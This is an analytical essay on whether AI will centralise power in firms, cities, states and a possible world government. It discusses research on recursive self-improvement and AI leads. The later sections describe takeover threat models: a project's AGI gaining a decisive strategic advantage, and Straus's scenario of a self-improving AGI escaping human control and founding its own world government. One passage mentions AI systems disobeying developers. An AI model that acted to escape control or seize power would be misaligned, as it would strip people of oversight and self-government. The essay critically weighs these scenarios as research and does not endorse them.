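Klein and Wieczorek (2026) try to explain in *The Headless Firm* why AI might enlarge some firms and shrink others. They start from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that a firm does a task itself when this is cheaper than buying it on the market. AI lowers both costs, so whether a firm grows or shrinks depends on which falls more.

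Their case for larger firms comes from a model by the economist Oliver Williamson, in which each layer of management passes on only part of what the layer above intended. If each of five layers preserves 90% of an instruction, 59% survives. If AI raises this to 97%, 86% survives, and the firm can add more layers. Klein and Wieczorek accept this argument for logistics, manufacturing and routine transactions, where good methods keep working for years.

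They argue that methods in law, medicine and software go out of date quickly. A large firm has to keep rewriting its internal tools, while an outside specialist can spread the cost of staying current over hundreds of clients. Firms in these fields should therefore buy more from specialists and do less themselves.

Buying from many specialists used to be expensive because their systems had to work together. Linking each of twenty suppliers directly to all the others takes 190 connections, while linking each to one shared standard takes 20. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use nearly the same arithmetic to argue for a headquarters, since a central office also replaces many connections with a few. The arithmetic supports having a hub, but it doesn't show whether the hub should be an owner or a technical standard that nobody owns.

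Someone must also check the results. For a task that involves k suppliers, Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of checking as

bk^γ + dqk²

The first term is the cost of checking each supplier's own work. If γ is below 1 because tests can be reused, this cost rises more slowly than the number of suppliers. The second term is the cost of checking that the suppliers' results agree, and q measures how often they have to. Doubling the number of suppliers quadruples this cost. A company can easily buy market research from several AI agents, but a bank would struggle to divide its ledger among them because every entry has to match.

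The theory is plausible, but there is little evidence for it yet. Klein and Wieczorek, who disclose that they founded a company selling products in this field, offer mainly anecdotes. One is WhatsApp, which served 450 million users with about 55 employees in 2014. But WhatsApp predates generative AI, and Facebook, a much larger firm, bought it that year. The findings of Kwon and colleagues also count against the theory. Concentration rose more in industries that spend heavily on research, which are presumably among those where knowledge changes fastest. Software also changes very quickly, and it has produced some of the largest companies in history.

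Even if the theory is right, small firms might not be very independent. Klein and Wieczorek expect a few huge companies to run the systems that connect thousands of specialists, with medium-sized firms squeezed out. A specialist whose customers all come through one such company may own its business but have little say over its prices or terms.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicts billion-dollar companies with one employee. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic let a model make the key decisions for a small shop. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the model failed to make a profit and made some comically bad choices. Later models may do much better. But firm size here means output, and by that measure a one-person company worth a billion dollars could be larger than a factory with a thousand workers. It would be better to test, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig propose,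 whether firms that adopt AI go on to centralise their decisions.

### Will AI disperse cities?

Large cities concentrate people without necessarily centralising decisions. In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall argued that businesses cluster partly because people learn from others nearby. Some now argue that AI will take over much of this exchange of knowledge, so fewer people will need to live in expensive cities.

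Similar forecasts have a poor record. Some Victorians thought railways and the telegraph would make cities obsolete, and Frances Cairncross's *The Death of Distance* argued much the same about telecommunications in 1997. Many economists now believe these technologies mostly helped large cities. AI may be different because it can answer a question itself, whereas a telephone only connects the caller to someone who knows the answer. The customer-support study fits this argument, since novices gained skills they might otherwise have learned from experienced colleagues.

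However, passing on knowledge is different from creating it. Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) examined 20 million research articles and 4 million patent applications, and found that remote teams were less likely to make breakthroughs than teams in one place. Research centres may therefore keep their advantage even if call centres and accountants spread out. People also live in cities to be near employers, customers and friends, and AI does not obviously replace any of these.

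It is unclear whether the economic advantage of cities was growing before AI. In simple comparisons, American city workers earned 20–25% more than rural workers in 1980 and over 35% more in 2010. But ambitious and skilled people tend to move to cities and would probably earn more anywhere. Butts, Jaworski and Kitchens (2023) correct for this and find that the wage advantage fell from about 16% in 1950 to 5% in 2010. If they are right, AI would speed up an existing decline.

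Economists often model the advantage by making output per person proportional to N^β, where N is a city's population and β is usually between 0.05 and 0.10. One forecast from 2026 is that β will fall by at least 0.01 by 2035. If it fell from 0.08 to 0.07, output per person in a city of ten million would be 17% higher than in a city of one million, instead of 20% higher. Such a small change would be hard to detect, because estimates of β depend heavily on where researchers draw a city's boundaries. A more revealing test would be whether the big-city wage advantage shrinks fastest for young workers in jobs exposed to AI, since the young have the most to learn from colleagues.

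Dispersal would not by itself decentralise government. France could spread its population evenly across the country and still make most decisions in Paris. Dispersal might slightly favour larger countries, though, because rich regions would have less reason to leave if income were more evenly spread.

### What carries over to governments

The evidence on communication tools probably applies best to governments, because ministries also have layers of officials who can decide for themselves or ask their superiors. The ambassador lost power for the same reason as the plant manager with an internal network, and Swedish school inspectors who could travel by train similarly reduced the power of local authorities. Local officials will probably decide less if a ministry uses AI to read reports from every district and reply the same day, but they may decide more if AI gives them good legal and technical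 advice and the ministry leaves the choice to them.

The growth of retail chains is much weaker evidence about the size of states. Walmart can enter a new town by opening a shop, but a state has no comparable way to expand into another state's territory. The ease of copying software also gives states much less reason to merge than it gives chains to expand, because governments can share software and stay independent, as Estonia and Finland do with X-Road.

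Competition also restrains firms more than governments. A chain that takes too many decisions away from its shops may lose customers to one that doesn't, so the arrangements that survive in business are some guide to what works. Citizens can't switch tax offices, and a minister may centralise a service to gain control even if it gets worse. Some governments leave powers with provinces because their constitutions require it, even if centralising them would work better.

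Larger firms can also change politics without changing the structure of the state. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that concentrated industries have more resources for lobbying, and that companies whose AI systems select and summarise the news can influence what voters know. A small, decentralised country could be especially vulnerable, since a foreign company may have far more money and expertise than the officials trying to regulate it.

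## Does AI let rulers depend on fewer people?

A ruler depends on soldiers to carry out his orders, officials to keep his records, and workers to earn the income he taxes. All of them can refuse, work slowly, hide what they earn or leave, so even a dictator has to give them some of what they want. AI could weaken this restraint. If machines can fight, administer and produce, and can monitor the people who still do these jobs, a ruler can ignore more of the population and decide more by himself. This route to centralisation, unlike the one based on local knowledge, doesn't require the ruler to govern well.

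### Soldiers and officials who refuse

Soldiers who refused orders have sometimes helped decide who governs. In August 1991, when hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. But a refusal matters much less if others don't join it. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the leadership found other commanders who would.

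Guimaraes (2016) presents a formal model of this in which soldiers can join a rebellion. The difficulty of rebelling is proportional to the number of soldiers who stay loyal, so it halves if half the army defects. A rebel leader who wins then has an army that could desert him too. If machines did the fighting and could not change sides, rebels would always face the whole army.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, extends the point to the civil service in Gultasli's interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. He says soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and officials who receive a legally doubtful order for mass surveillance would probably question it and delay carrying it out. Developers might instead build AI workers for "complete obedience". Replacing officials with such workers would centralise power even if no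 law changed, because officials who can stall an order have some say in the decision.

The argument depends heavily on AI systems obeying the ruler. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, distinguishes the danger that AI systems overpower humanity from the danger that the people who control them do so. A ruler who can't exclude the first danger would be replacing officials he doesn't fully trust with machines he doesn't fully trust either. Developers could also build in some disobedience, for example by making a military system check whether an order is lawful. The ruler would then depend on whoever can remove that check, though it would do little to limit him if one office could remove it alone.

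### Workers and taxpayers

Rose Hadshar, also at Forethought, emphasises labour more than force. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she describes labour as something valuable that nobody can take from a person, even by locking them up. If AI can do all economically useful work, most people will have nothing left to withhold. A government could fund itself from the AI industry, much as some autocracies do from oil, and would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

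In Hadshar's scenario, countries like the United States still hold elections, but party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems, and the candidate who promises the most generous state handouts wins. A few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment, and they also influence what voters believe. Voters go along with this because they are getting richer.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) considers a world with both human-level AI and humanoid robots, in which neither a country's output nor its military power depends on its population. Elites would then have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to pay for a universal basic income. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that is bad enough to prepare for. He also argues that industrial countries built welfare states to ward off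 socialist revolutions. If that was the main reason, elites could stop paying once revolution was no longer a threat.

Pensioners do not fit this theory well. They mostly neither work nor fight, yet pensions are among the largest items of public spending in rich democracies. Pensioners have votes, and politicians are afraid of losing those votes. People without economic leverage can therefore do well as long as elections decide who governs. Hadshar's scenario is more worrying than Carvalho's in this respect, because it explains how elections might continue without deciding who governs.

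The writers also disagree about whether wider access to AI would help. Hadshar wants more people to have computing power, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. Carvalho favours competition policy, but observes that elites could stop needing workers even if the leading AI companies had no protection from competitors. Wide access is therefore a much better remedy for concentrated power than for workers' loss of bargaining power. If ten thousand firms each owned cheap AI and robots, workers would lose their leverage even though no single firm had gained control.

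The speed of AI-driven change could centralise power even while rulers still need soldiers and taxpayers, because parliaments may act too slowly to keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. They calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours on that timescale. Davidson, talking to Gultasli, worries that democracies facing crises at that pace might hand their decisions to one trusted leader.

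One objection is that nearly everyone would lose from extreme concentration of power, including many people who are powerful today, so they should be able to stop it. Hadshar accepts that almost nobody wants this outcome, but replies that people may not notice it in time, that wars or unemployment may distract them, and that high returns on capital may buy off much of the current elite. The point about noticing is fairly convincing, since deals between governments and AI companies are often secret. The point about buying people off is less convincing, because a small group that has to pay the rest of the elite for its consent still depends on them.

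### Rulers who already live without taxes

Oil provides the best historical evidence on governments that need little from their citizens. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. One reason he gave was that they could tax lightly and spend generously on patronage. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it remained one. The evidence better fits the idea that oil helps existing autocrats survive than the idea that it destroys established democracies, and the same may be true of revenue from AI.

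The Gulf monarchies complicate the argument in two ways. First, their rulers give citizens free health care and well-paid public jobs although they hardly need their taxes. These benefits are gifts that citizens have limited power to defend, but they are far from the destitution Carvalho fears. Second, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population. The economy would stop without them, yet they have no vote and little influence, because employers can replace each of them individually. People who are needed collectively have much less power if they cannot organise. AI might therefore take less political power from badly organised workers than the argument suggests, since they had little to begin with.

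### From fewer supporters to larger countries

A ruler who needs fewer supporters may also prefer a larger country. Spolaore describes a version of the line model of country size with self-interested rulers, called Leviathans after Thomas Hobbes's book. Each ruler keeps the tax revenue left after paying for the government. To stay in power, he only has to keep a share δ of his people above some minimum level of well-being. In the model, ga is what people lose per unit of distance from their government, and k is the fixed cost of running a government.

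Suppose everyone pays the same tax. The people who are cheapest to satisfy live nearest the capital, because its policies suit them best, so the ruler relies on them. If there are N countries of equal length, the last supporter he needs lives δ/(2N) from the capital. She loses gaδ/(2N) by living that far away, and he has to keep the tax low enough to make up for it. Averaged over the world's population, the rulers' income per head is therefore

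R = c − gaδ/(2N) − kN

where c does not depend on the number of countries. The derivative is zero when gaδ/(2N²) = k, which gives

N = √(gaδ/2k)

This is the efficient number of countries if δ is one half, and the larger number that majority voting produces if δ is 1. The table keeps ga at 16, as in the earlier examples, and rounds to whole countries.

| Share of people the ruler must satisfy (δ) | Countries if k = 0.04 | Countries if k = 0.01 |
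|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 | 28 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 |
| 12.5% | 5 | 10 |
| 2% | 2 | 4 |

*On the Number and Size of Nations* argues that democratisation leads to secessions, because rulers who need broader support do better with smaller and more uniform countries. AI could reverse this. For example, if it lowers δ, the share of the population whose support a ruler needs, from 50% to 12.5% and nothing else changes, the number of countries falls from 10 to 5. People near the borders suffer most. Their loss from living far from the capital rises from 0.8 to 1.6 each, while the loss of the ruler's last supporter falls from 0.4 to 0.2. But AI may also reduce k, the cost of running a government. If k falls to 0.01 as well, there are again 10 countries with roughly the old borders, but their rulers are richer and less accountable.

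Rulers can get most of the benefit without changing borders. In the example, the drop in δ to 12.5% raises their income by 0.4 per head if the number of countries falls to five. If all ten countries keep their borders, it still raises their income by 0.3 per head, because each ruler can now tax everyone more heavily. A war or merger is worthwhile only if it costs less than the remaining 0.1. The model therefore supports the prediction of more power at the top much more strongly than that of larger states.

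It also assumes that territory goes to whichever ruler values it most, so borders maximise the combined returns of all rulers. The economist David Friedman explains this assumption in his Independent Institute review of *The Size of Nations*, Alesina and Spolaore's book on the same subject. The assumption would make sense if dictators could trade provinces easily, but a dictator who sold his whole country would lose the army that protects him and his money, and conquest often destroys much of what the winner wanted.

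Friedman also questions whether a dictator can ignore anyone. If he must keep every group content enough not to revolt, δ is 1, and dictatorship leads to countries as small as those that voters would choose. The case for larger states therefore requires a ruler who can suppress revolt easily, and AI that only replaced clerks would do little to strengthen that case. The rulers of the Gulf monarchies need little from most of their residents, but Kuwait and Qatar are tiny. Rulers' preferences about the size of their countries matter little if stronger states defend the existing borders, as a coalition led by the United States did when it drove Iraq out of Kuwait after the 1990 annexation.

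Rulers who need less support from their people do not always interfere more in their lives. Spolaore argues that rulers who need wide support have more reason to make their populations alike, through schools, propaganda or force. The Ottoman government needed little popular consent and could tolerate very different minorities. A ruler with an AI army might likewise leave languages and religions alone, as long as nobody threatened him. Such neglect would be much better for minorities than persecution, but they would have no way to make it last.

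### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI helps autocrats comes from the 2010s. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of almost three million Chinese government contracts with news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. They found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

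Testing whether the technology worked was harder, because the places that buy it are often those with the most unrest. Beraja and his colleagues dealt with this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside officials' control. Weather that normally encourages protest had less effect in places that had already bought more of the technology. The contracts also funded innovation that could make later repression easier. The firms that won them produced about 50% more software over the next two years, some of it for commercial customers.

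This is good evidence that surveillance reduces local unrest, although the places that bought more cameras may also have strengthened their policing in other ways. It is weaker evidence that the government came to depend on fewer people. Someone still has to track down the protesters that cameras identify, and China also employs millions of neighbourhood workers to monitor residents. During the period studied, AI probably made these people more effective without replacing them.

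Surveillance that deters a local protest over unpaid wages may be much less useful when people in dozens of cities are angry about the same thing. In November 2022, protests against covid restrictions broke out in many Chinese cities despite the cameras. Police later traced many of the participants, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The virus was spreading so quickly that the government might have had to drop them anyway.

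In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja and his colleagues later found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years when they had unrest at home. The purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of their institutions. This may only mean that governments buy surveillance AI when they are already becoming more repressive, but it shows that a ruler can import these tools without having an AI industry of his own. He then depends less on his own police and more on a foreign supplier. Carvalho warns that AI companies could one day cut off a country's access to AI, which would be something like calling a national strike against it.

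### Rulers misled by their own data

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI may harm the autocrats who rely on it. Democratic governments learn about their mistakes from elections, a free press and open complaints. An autocrat suppresses much of this information, so he may hope to learn what people think by using AI to analyse their behaviour. But people who know that the state is watching change what they say and do. The system then learns from this misleading behaviour, and its reports reassure the ruler that his policies are working.

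In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang trained censorship software on Chinese data and found that it became less accurate the more censorship and repression there had already been. It did particularly badly in a crisis, when people suddenly said what they really thought. Adding more data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem, but data from the free world helped. This suggests that an autocracy's AI may work better if other countries are free, an advantage that a single world dictatorship would lack.

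The argument shows that AI is unlikely to make autocrats wise, but badly informed autocrats don't necessarily lose power. Stalin's government survived the famine of the early 1930s, and Mao remained in power after a much deadlier one. Misleading data is most dangerous to a ruler when it concerns his generals and police. If machines have replaced them, he can be badly wrong about public opinion for a long time without losing power. The argument is therefore a much stronger objection to today's surveillance than to the fully automated state that Carvalho imagines.

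### Could private groups gain more than the state?

Samuel Hammond expects AI to weaken liberal governments. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), he argues that AI spreads much faster among private users than through the public sector, and that constitutional rights restrict governments more than companies. If AI could detect lies almost perfectly, an employer could secretly analyse a recording of a worker's face, but an American court still could not force a defendant to incriminate himself. Private organisations would then take over more of the work of monitoring people and keeping order. Hammond thinks governments that notice the threat will be tempted to respond with totalitarian controls.

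Hammond is probably right that public administration adopts AI slowly, but ordinary people do not necessarily gain the power that governments lose. If employers or platforms do the monitoring, decisions move from ministries to companies, and the people affected may have even less say than before. Carvalho also expects AI companies to become very powerful, but thinks national-security concerns will bring them into the state as private-public partnerships. Much therefore depends on whether governments can control these companies. Hammond's forecast is more plausible where courts protect firms from the government, and Carvalho's is more plausible where governments treat AI mainly as a weapon.

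Hammond also cites research suggesting that easier monitoring doesn't always let rulers manage with fewer people. Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the American federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905, as railways and telegraph lines reached different parts of the country at different times. While officials were hard to monitor, politicians relied on small networks of people they trusted. Once monitoring became easier, the bureaucracy grew, though the government presumably depended less on any one official, since politicians could now supervise strangers in jobs they had once given only to people they trusted. AI could have the same effect as long as it can monitor officials but not replace them. Hammond is unsure whether it will, because AI might let regulators write far more detailed rules but might also let them enforce those rules with hardly any staff.

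### AI on the side of parliaments and courts

Davidson thinks democracies can keep up by using AI. For example, Britain and Germany might spend months negotiating an arms agreement. Each government could instead explain its military, economic and political constraints to an AI system, and the two systems could compare thousands of possible deals and propose one within a day. Elected leaders would still make the decision. This would weaken the case for letting a single leader handle emergencies, because consultation would be faster.

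Who benefits from faster institutions also depends on which ones have AI. A president with excellent AI advisers and a parliament with none would be worse than two equally slow institutions. Hadshar therefore wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists to have access to the best models, and the public to have AI tools for checking facts. She also told Qureshi that she would prefer several competing developers under an international body to one institution that does all the development.

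These measures would help people notice an abuse of power and argue against it. They would do less to replace the leverage that soldiers, officials and workers have today. A court with a good AI model might rule within an hour that an order is illegal, but the ruling would restrain the government only if the people or machines that receive the order don't carry it out.

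## Could a lead in AI make one power a world government?

AI that lets a ruler manage with fewer soldiers and officials at home could also help him dominate other countries. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) examines the most extreme version of this idea. It suggests that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can, might end up governing the world.

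1. Control premise: The first project to build AGI controls how its AI systems and their successors behave.
2. Explosion premise: AGI leads to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that capabilities rise very fast. The explosion continues until AI is far beyond human ability, and little of it happens outside the project.
3. Advantage premise: This gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world.
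4. Inaction premise: Nobody stops the project in time.

Conclusion: The project becomes a de facto world government.

Forethought thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely but does not predict this outcome. It presents the note as work in progress, calls its examples of what the project could do speculative, and lists other outcomes, such as competitors soon catching up. It claims only that nobody can rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated. That is a weak claim, because it is hard to rule out much about a technology that does not exist yet.

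The argument also requires the explosion to be fast, long and concentrated, which makes six conditions that must all hold. If each had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the conclusion would have about a 12% chance. These numbers are only illustrative, but even a 12% chance of one power governing everyone would be very serious.

### Companies, governments and AI systems as rulers

Forethought considers a private company the least likely to reach this position. The company's own government starts with far more soldiers and weapons, can monitor what the company is doing, and can take control of it by force or the threat of force. A project run by a government has no authority above it with these powers.

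This is convincing as long as officials notice in time and do not already depend on the company's systems. However, a government that takes over the leading company also gains its lead in AI. These reasons therefore make it much less likely that a chief executive will govern the world, but they only slightly reduce the chance that someone will.

Straus (2025), in *AI will create a World Government*, drops the assumption that people will control AGI. He expects the first AGI to improve itself so quickly that it outpaces any other, stops rivals from emerging and sets up its own world government to secure itself and make the world stable. Straus thinks people could at best hope to persuade it to consult them. He considers federalism a better model than democracy when AGI and people are so unequal, and thinks an AGI that could detect every serious threat might leave people free to run most of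 their own affairs. The world government he describes could therefore be decentralised, but people would have no way to ensure it stayed that way.

Straus's argument that this is nearly inevitable is weak. He claims that AGI is inevitable if it is possible, because anything possible will happen given enough time, and then concludes that it is coming soon. That doesn't follow, since enough time might be a thousand years. Even if AGI is inevitable, it doesn't follow that the first one will be unmatchable. That depends on the same questions about speed and concentration that Forethought's argument raises.

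Current evidence gives little support to the control premise either. According to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have backed some kind of slowdown after a series of incidents in which AI behaved in unpredictable and disturbing ways. Developers can still get most of what they want from today's models, but the premise must also hold for successors that AI systems have largely designed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that sudden progress would leave less time for safeguards. A faster intelligence explosion would therefore make the project less likely to stay in control.

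Losing control of an AI system would not necessarily produce the government that Straus expects. The system could disobey its developers long before it was able to rule anyone, and the developers might then shut it down.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI companies have published figures on how much of their work AI now does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how chatbots that wrote snippets of code gave way to agents that write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's figure that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before early 2025. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) describes.

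These figures show that researchers use AI heavily, but they don't show that each generation of AI speeds up the next by enough to cause an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this feedback would have to be. Progress becomes self-sustaining, in their sense, if it would keep accelerating without any growth in the number of researchers or the amount of computing power. Their condition, in simpler notation, is

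r × u × c > 1

- r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithms are more efficient if they need less computing power to train a model of a given ability.
- u is the proportional rise in research effort that comes from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- c is the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

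One extra point of progress raises research effort by u. This eventually makes algorithms more efficient by a proportion ru, which adds cru points. If cru is more than one, each point leads to more than one further point.

Both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1, and the estimate for c is 6.5. The condition therefore holds if u is more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. To estimate u, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet (released in February 2025), which scored 16 points lower. They assume that AI did little for engineers' productivity then, and use a report by Anthropic staff that it now makes them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, so u is about 9%. For u to reach 15%, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold.

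The 9% estimate is probably too high for the period as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would put u at 2–4%. But the effect of each extra point seems to be growing, which the average doesn't show. The threshold is also uncertain. OpenAI said in July that internal AI coding's share of the company's research computing had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than it used to. If r were only 0.5, u would have to exceed 31%.

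In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The result is therefore decent evidence that self-sustaining acceleration had not begun by mid-2026, but it offers little evidence about 2028.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that if the supply of chips for running AI grows 2.5-fold a year, and each chip can run ten times as many copies of a model every year, the number of AI systems doing research will grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4%. The estimate of growth may be right, but discoveries will not increase in proportion if the AI systems have to wait for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues list computing power for experiments, data and human judgement among the possible bottlenecks. Local opposition to data centres could also slow progress.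 It led companies to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

AI may also quickly make the easy improvements and then struggle with the rest. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. METR tested something like this using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. According to The Decoder, METR gave six AI models the code from the 78th record and a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found most of the easy improvements, but the leading companies' own code must also be highly optimised.

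Even if AI progress does accelerate, the acceleration might be too narrow to support Forethought's argument. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate first in tasks a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. Dominating the world also requires running factories, moving troops and predicting what foreign leaders will do. A project could be years ahead in mathematics but only slightly ahead in these other tasks.

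### How concentrated is AI?

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024) that the cost of training a leading model was growing two- to threefold a year and would pass a billion dollars by 2027. Most universities and start-ups cannot afford a billion dollars, but it is only about 2% of France's annual defence budget. Competing costs much more than training a single model, because developers also need computing power for experiments and have to keep up with each new generation. The historian Niall Ferguson warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that financing the industry could take up to $9 trillion over five years. He puts the number of companies in the race at around five, perhaps only two and at most a dozen.

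Most of the large computing clusters are in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that the United States had 75% of the computing power in its sample and China had 15%, although the sample covered only 10–20% of the world's total. More recently, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. But the location of chips does not determine who controls them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Chinese developers have rented chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, though tighter American rules have now made this harder.

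More computing power has also produced a smaller lead than one might expect. Epoch AI lists the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at almost the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier, although DeepSeek seems to have used about a seventh of the computing power to train it. The estimate of GPT-5's training compute is speculative, but the comparison fits the general pattern that followers can repeat a result with far fewer resources than leaders needed to achieve it first.

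An intelligence explosion could happen without producing a leader. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several groups that share some of their improvements, and finds that research can become self-amplifying across the groups as a whole even if it is not within any one of them. This is a good reason to consider how fast AI improves separately from how concentrated it becomes. If progress depends on ideas moving between companies, a project that cut itself off to protect its secrets might slow down.

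### How long do leads last?

Leads on the Epoch Capabilities Index have been short since early 2024. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, a new model took first place 17 times, and Epoch AI found that the median lead was about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score, however small, and some of the changes are within the margin of error.

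First place sometimes passed between models from the same company, however. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days, and then its o1 led for another 98, so the company was ahead for more than six months. Turnover is also a poor measure of how far the United States is ahead of other countries, because first place can pass from OpenAI to Anthropic to Google without leaving the United States. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, while Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation similarly put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, and Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could now widen to nine.

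El Financiero disagrees, saying China is rapidly closing the gap. It cites Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026 that nearly matched Anthropic's best model at a fraction of the price. It also reports a test in which seven models built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most produced a fully working site, but Kimi K3 did it for $11.91, compared with $48.99 for Anthropic's Fable 5. This is strong evidence that Chinese models offer good value, but a test most models pass cannot show which is the most capable.

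Countries without a leading AI company can use open models, whose files anyone can download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and scored 8 points lower. Four months may understate the gap, since 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Still, a government with enough chips can run AI that is less than a year behind. Staying that close depends on developers continuing to publish their best models, and many of those developers are Chinese companies that could stop.

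How much a lead of a few months matters depends on the speed of progress. If AI research accelerates once a model passes some threshold, only the leader advances at the faster pace until the next group passes it too. The table shows how long the leader's progress in that time would have taken at the old pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests a doubling of the pace within a year, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts that technology in general will advance about ten times as fast.

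| Lead | Length | Progress at twice the old pace | Progress at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top model over the next (median) | 7 weeks | 3 months | 16 months |
| Closed models over open ones | 4 months | 8 months | 3.3 years |
| American models over Chinese ones | 7 months | 14 months | 5.8 years |

At the faster pace, even seven weeks could bring more than a year's progress. The premises about speed and concentration therefore support each other, and recent changes in who leads are weaker evidence against the argument than they seem.

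Followers could also fall further behind if they had nothing to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader. They can train on the answers of American models, adopt proven methods, and perhaps steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind with this help and would be 13 to 14 months behind without it. A project in the middle of an intelligence explosion might well keep its best models secret, so the longer lag may be more relevant. But theft would also become more valuable, and a rival who stole the model's files could catch up in a day.

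Nobody knows how long a lead in AI would have to be to make one power a world government. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China is far enough, and says none of them seemed to have a clear answer. Forethought's advantage premise has the same problem, because no one knows how many index points ahead a power would need to be to dominate the world.

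### Would better AI win wars?

Domination requires either winning wars or making it obvious that one would win them. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple theory of how numbers and quality affect battles. Suppose one side has A weapons, each with effectiveness a, and the other has B weapons with effectiveness b. If every weapon can fire at any enemy weapon in range, the first side wins when

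aA² > bB²

Numbers matter so much because a larger force destroys more of the enemy and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A small state with 1,000 drones can match 3,000 enemy drones only if each of its drones is nine times as effective. If weapons can only fight one at a time, as in a narrow pass, the numbers are not squared, and each drone needs to be only three times as effective.

Better AI would make weapons more effective, but in open battle, doubling their effectiveness helps only as much as having 41% more of them. A country with superb software could therefore lose to one with adequate software and many more factories. This may favour China, which already makes most of the world's commercial drones. In testimony to Congress, Chan said that Chinese policymakers are aiming less for AGI than for the wide use of AI in manufacturing and other industries. AI that could design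 and run factories could let a country overcome its lack of them, but even a superintelligence would need time to build them.

Cheap drones have helped smaller states to defend themselves. Ukraine had almost no navy left in 2022, yet it used sea drones and missiles to drive most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of Crimea. A defender can also succeed without outright victory if conquest would take more money and lives than the attacker will accept. But Russia soon built drones in huge numbers, and Ukraine has relied on foreign money and imported parts. The war suggests that AI weapons let small states with rich allies hold out longer, but that a long war still favours whichever side can produce more.

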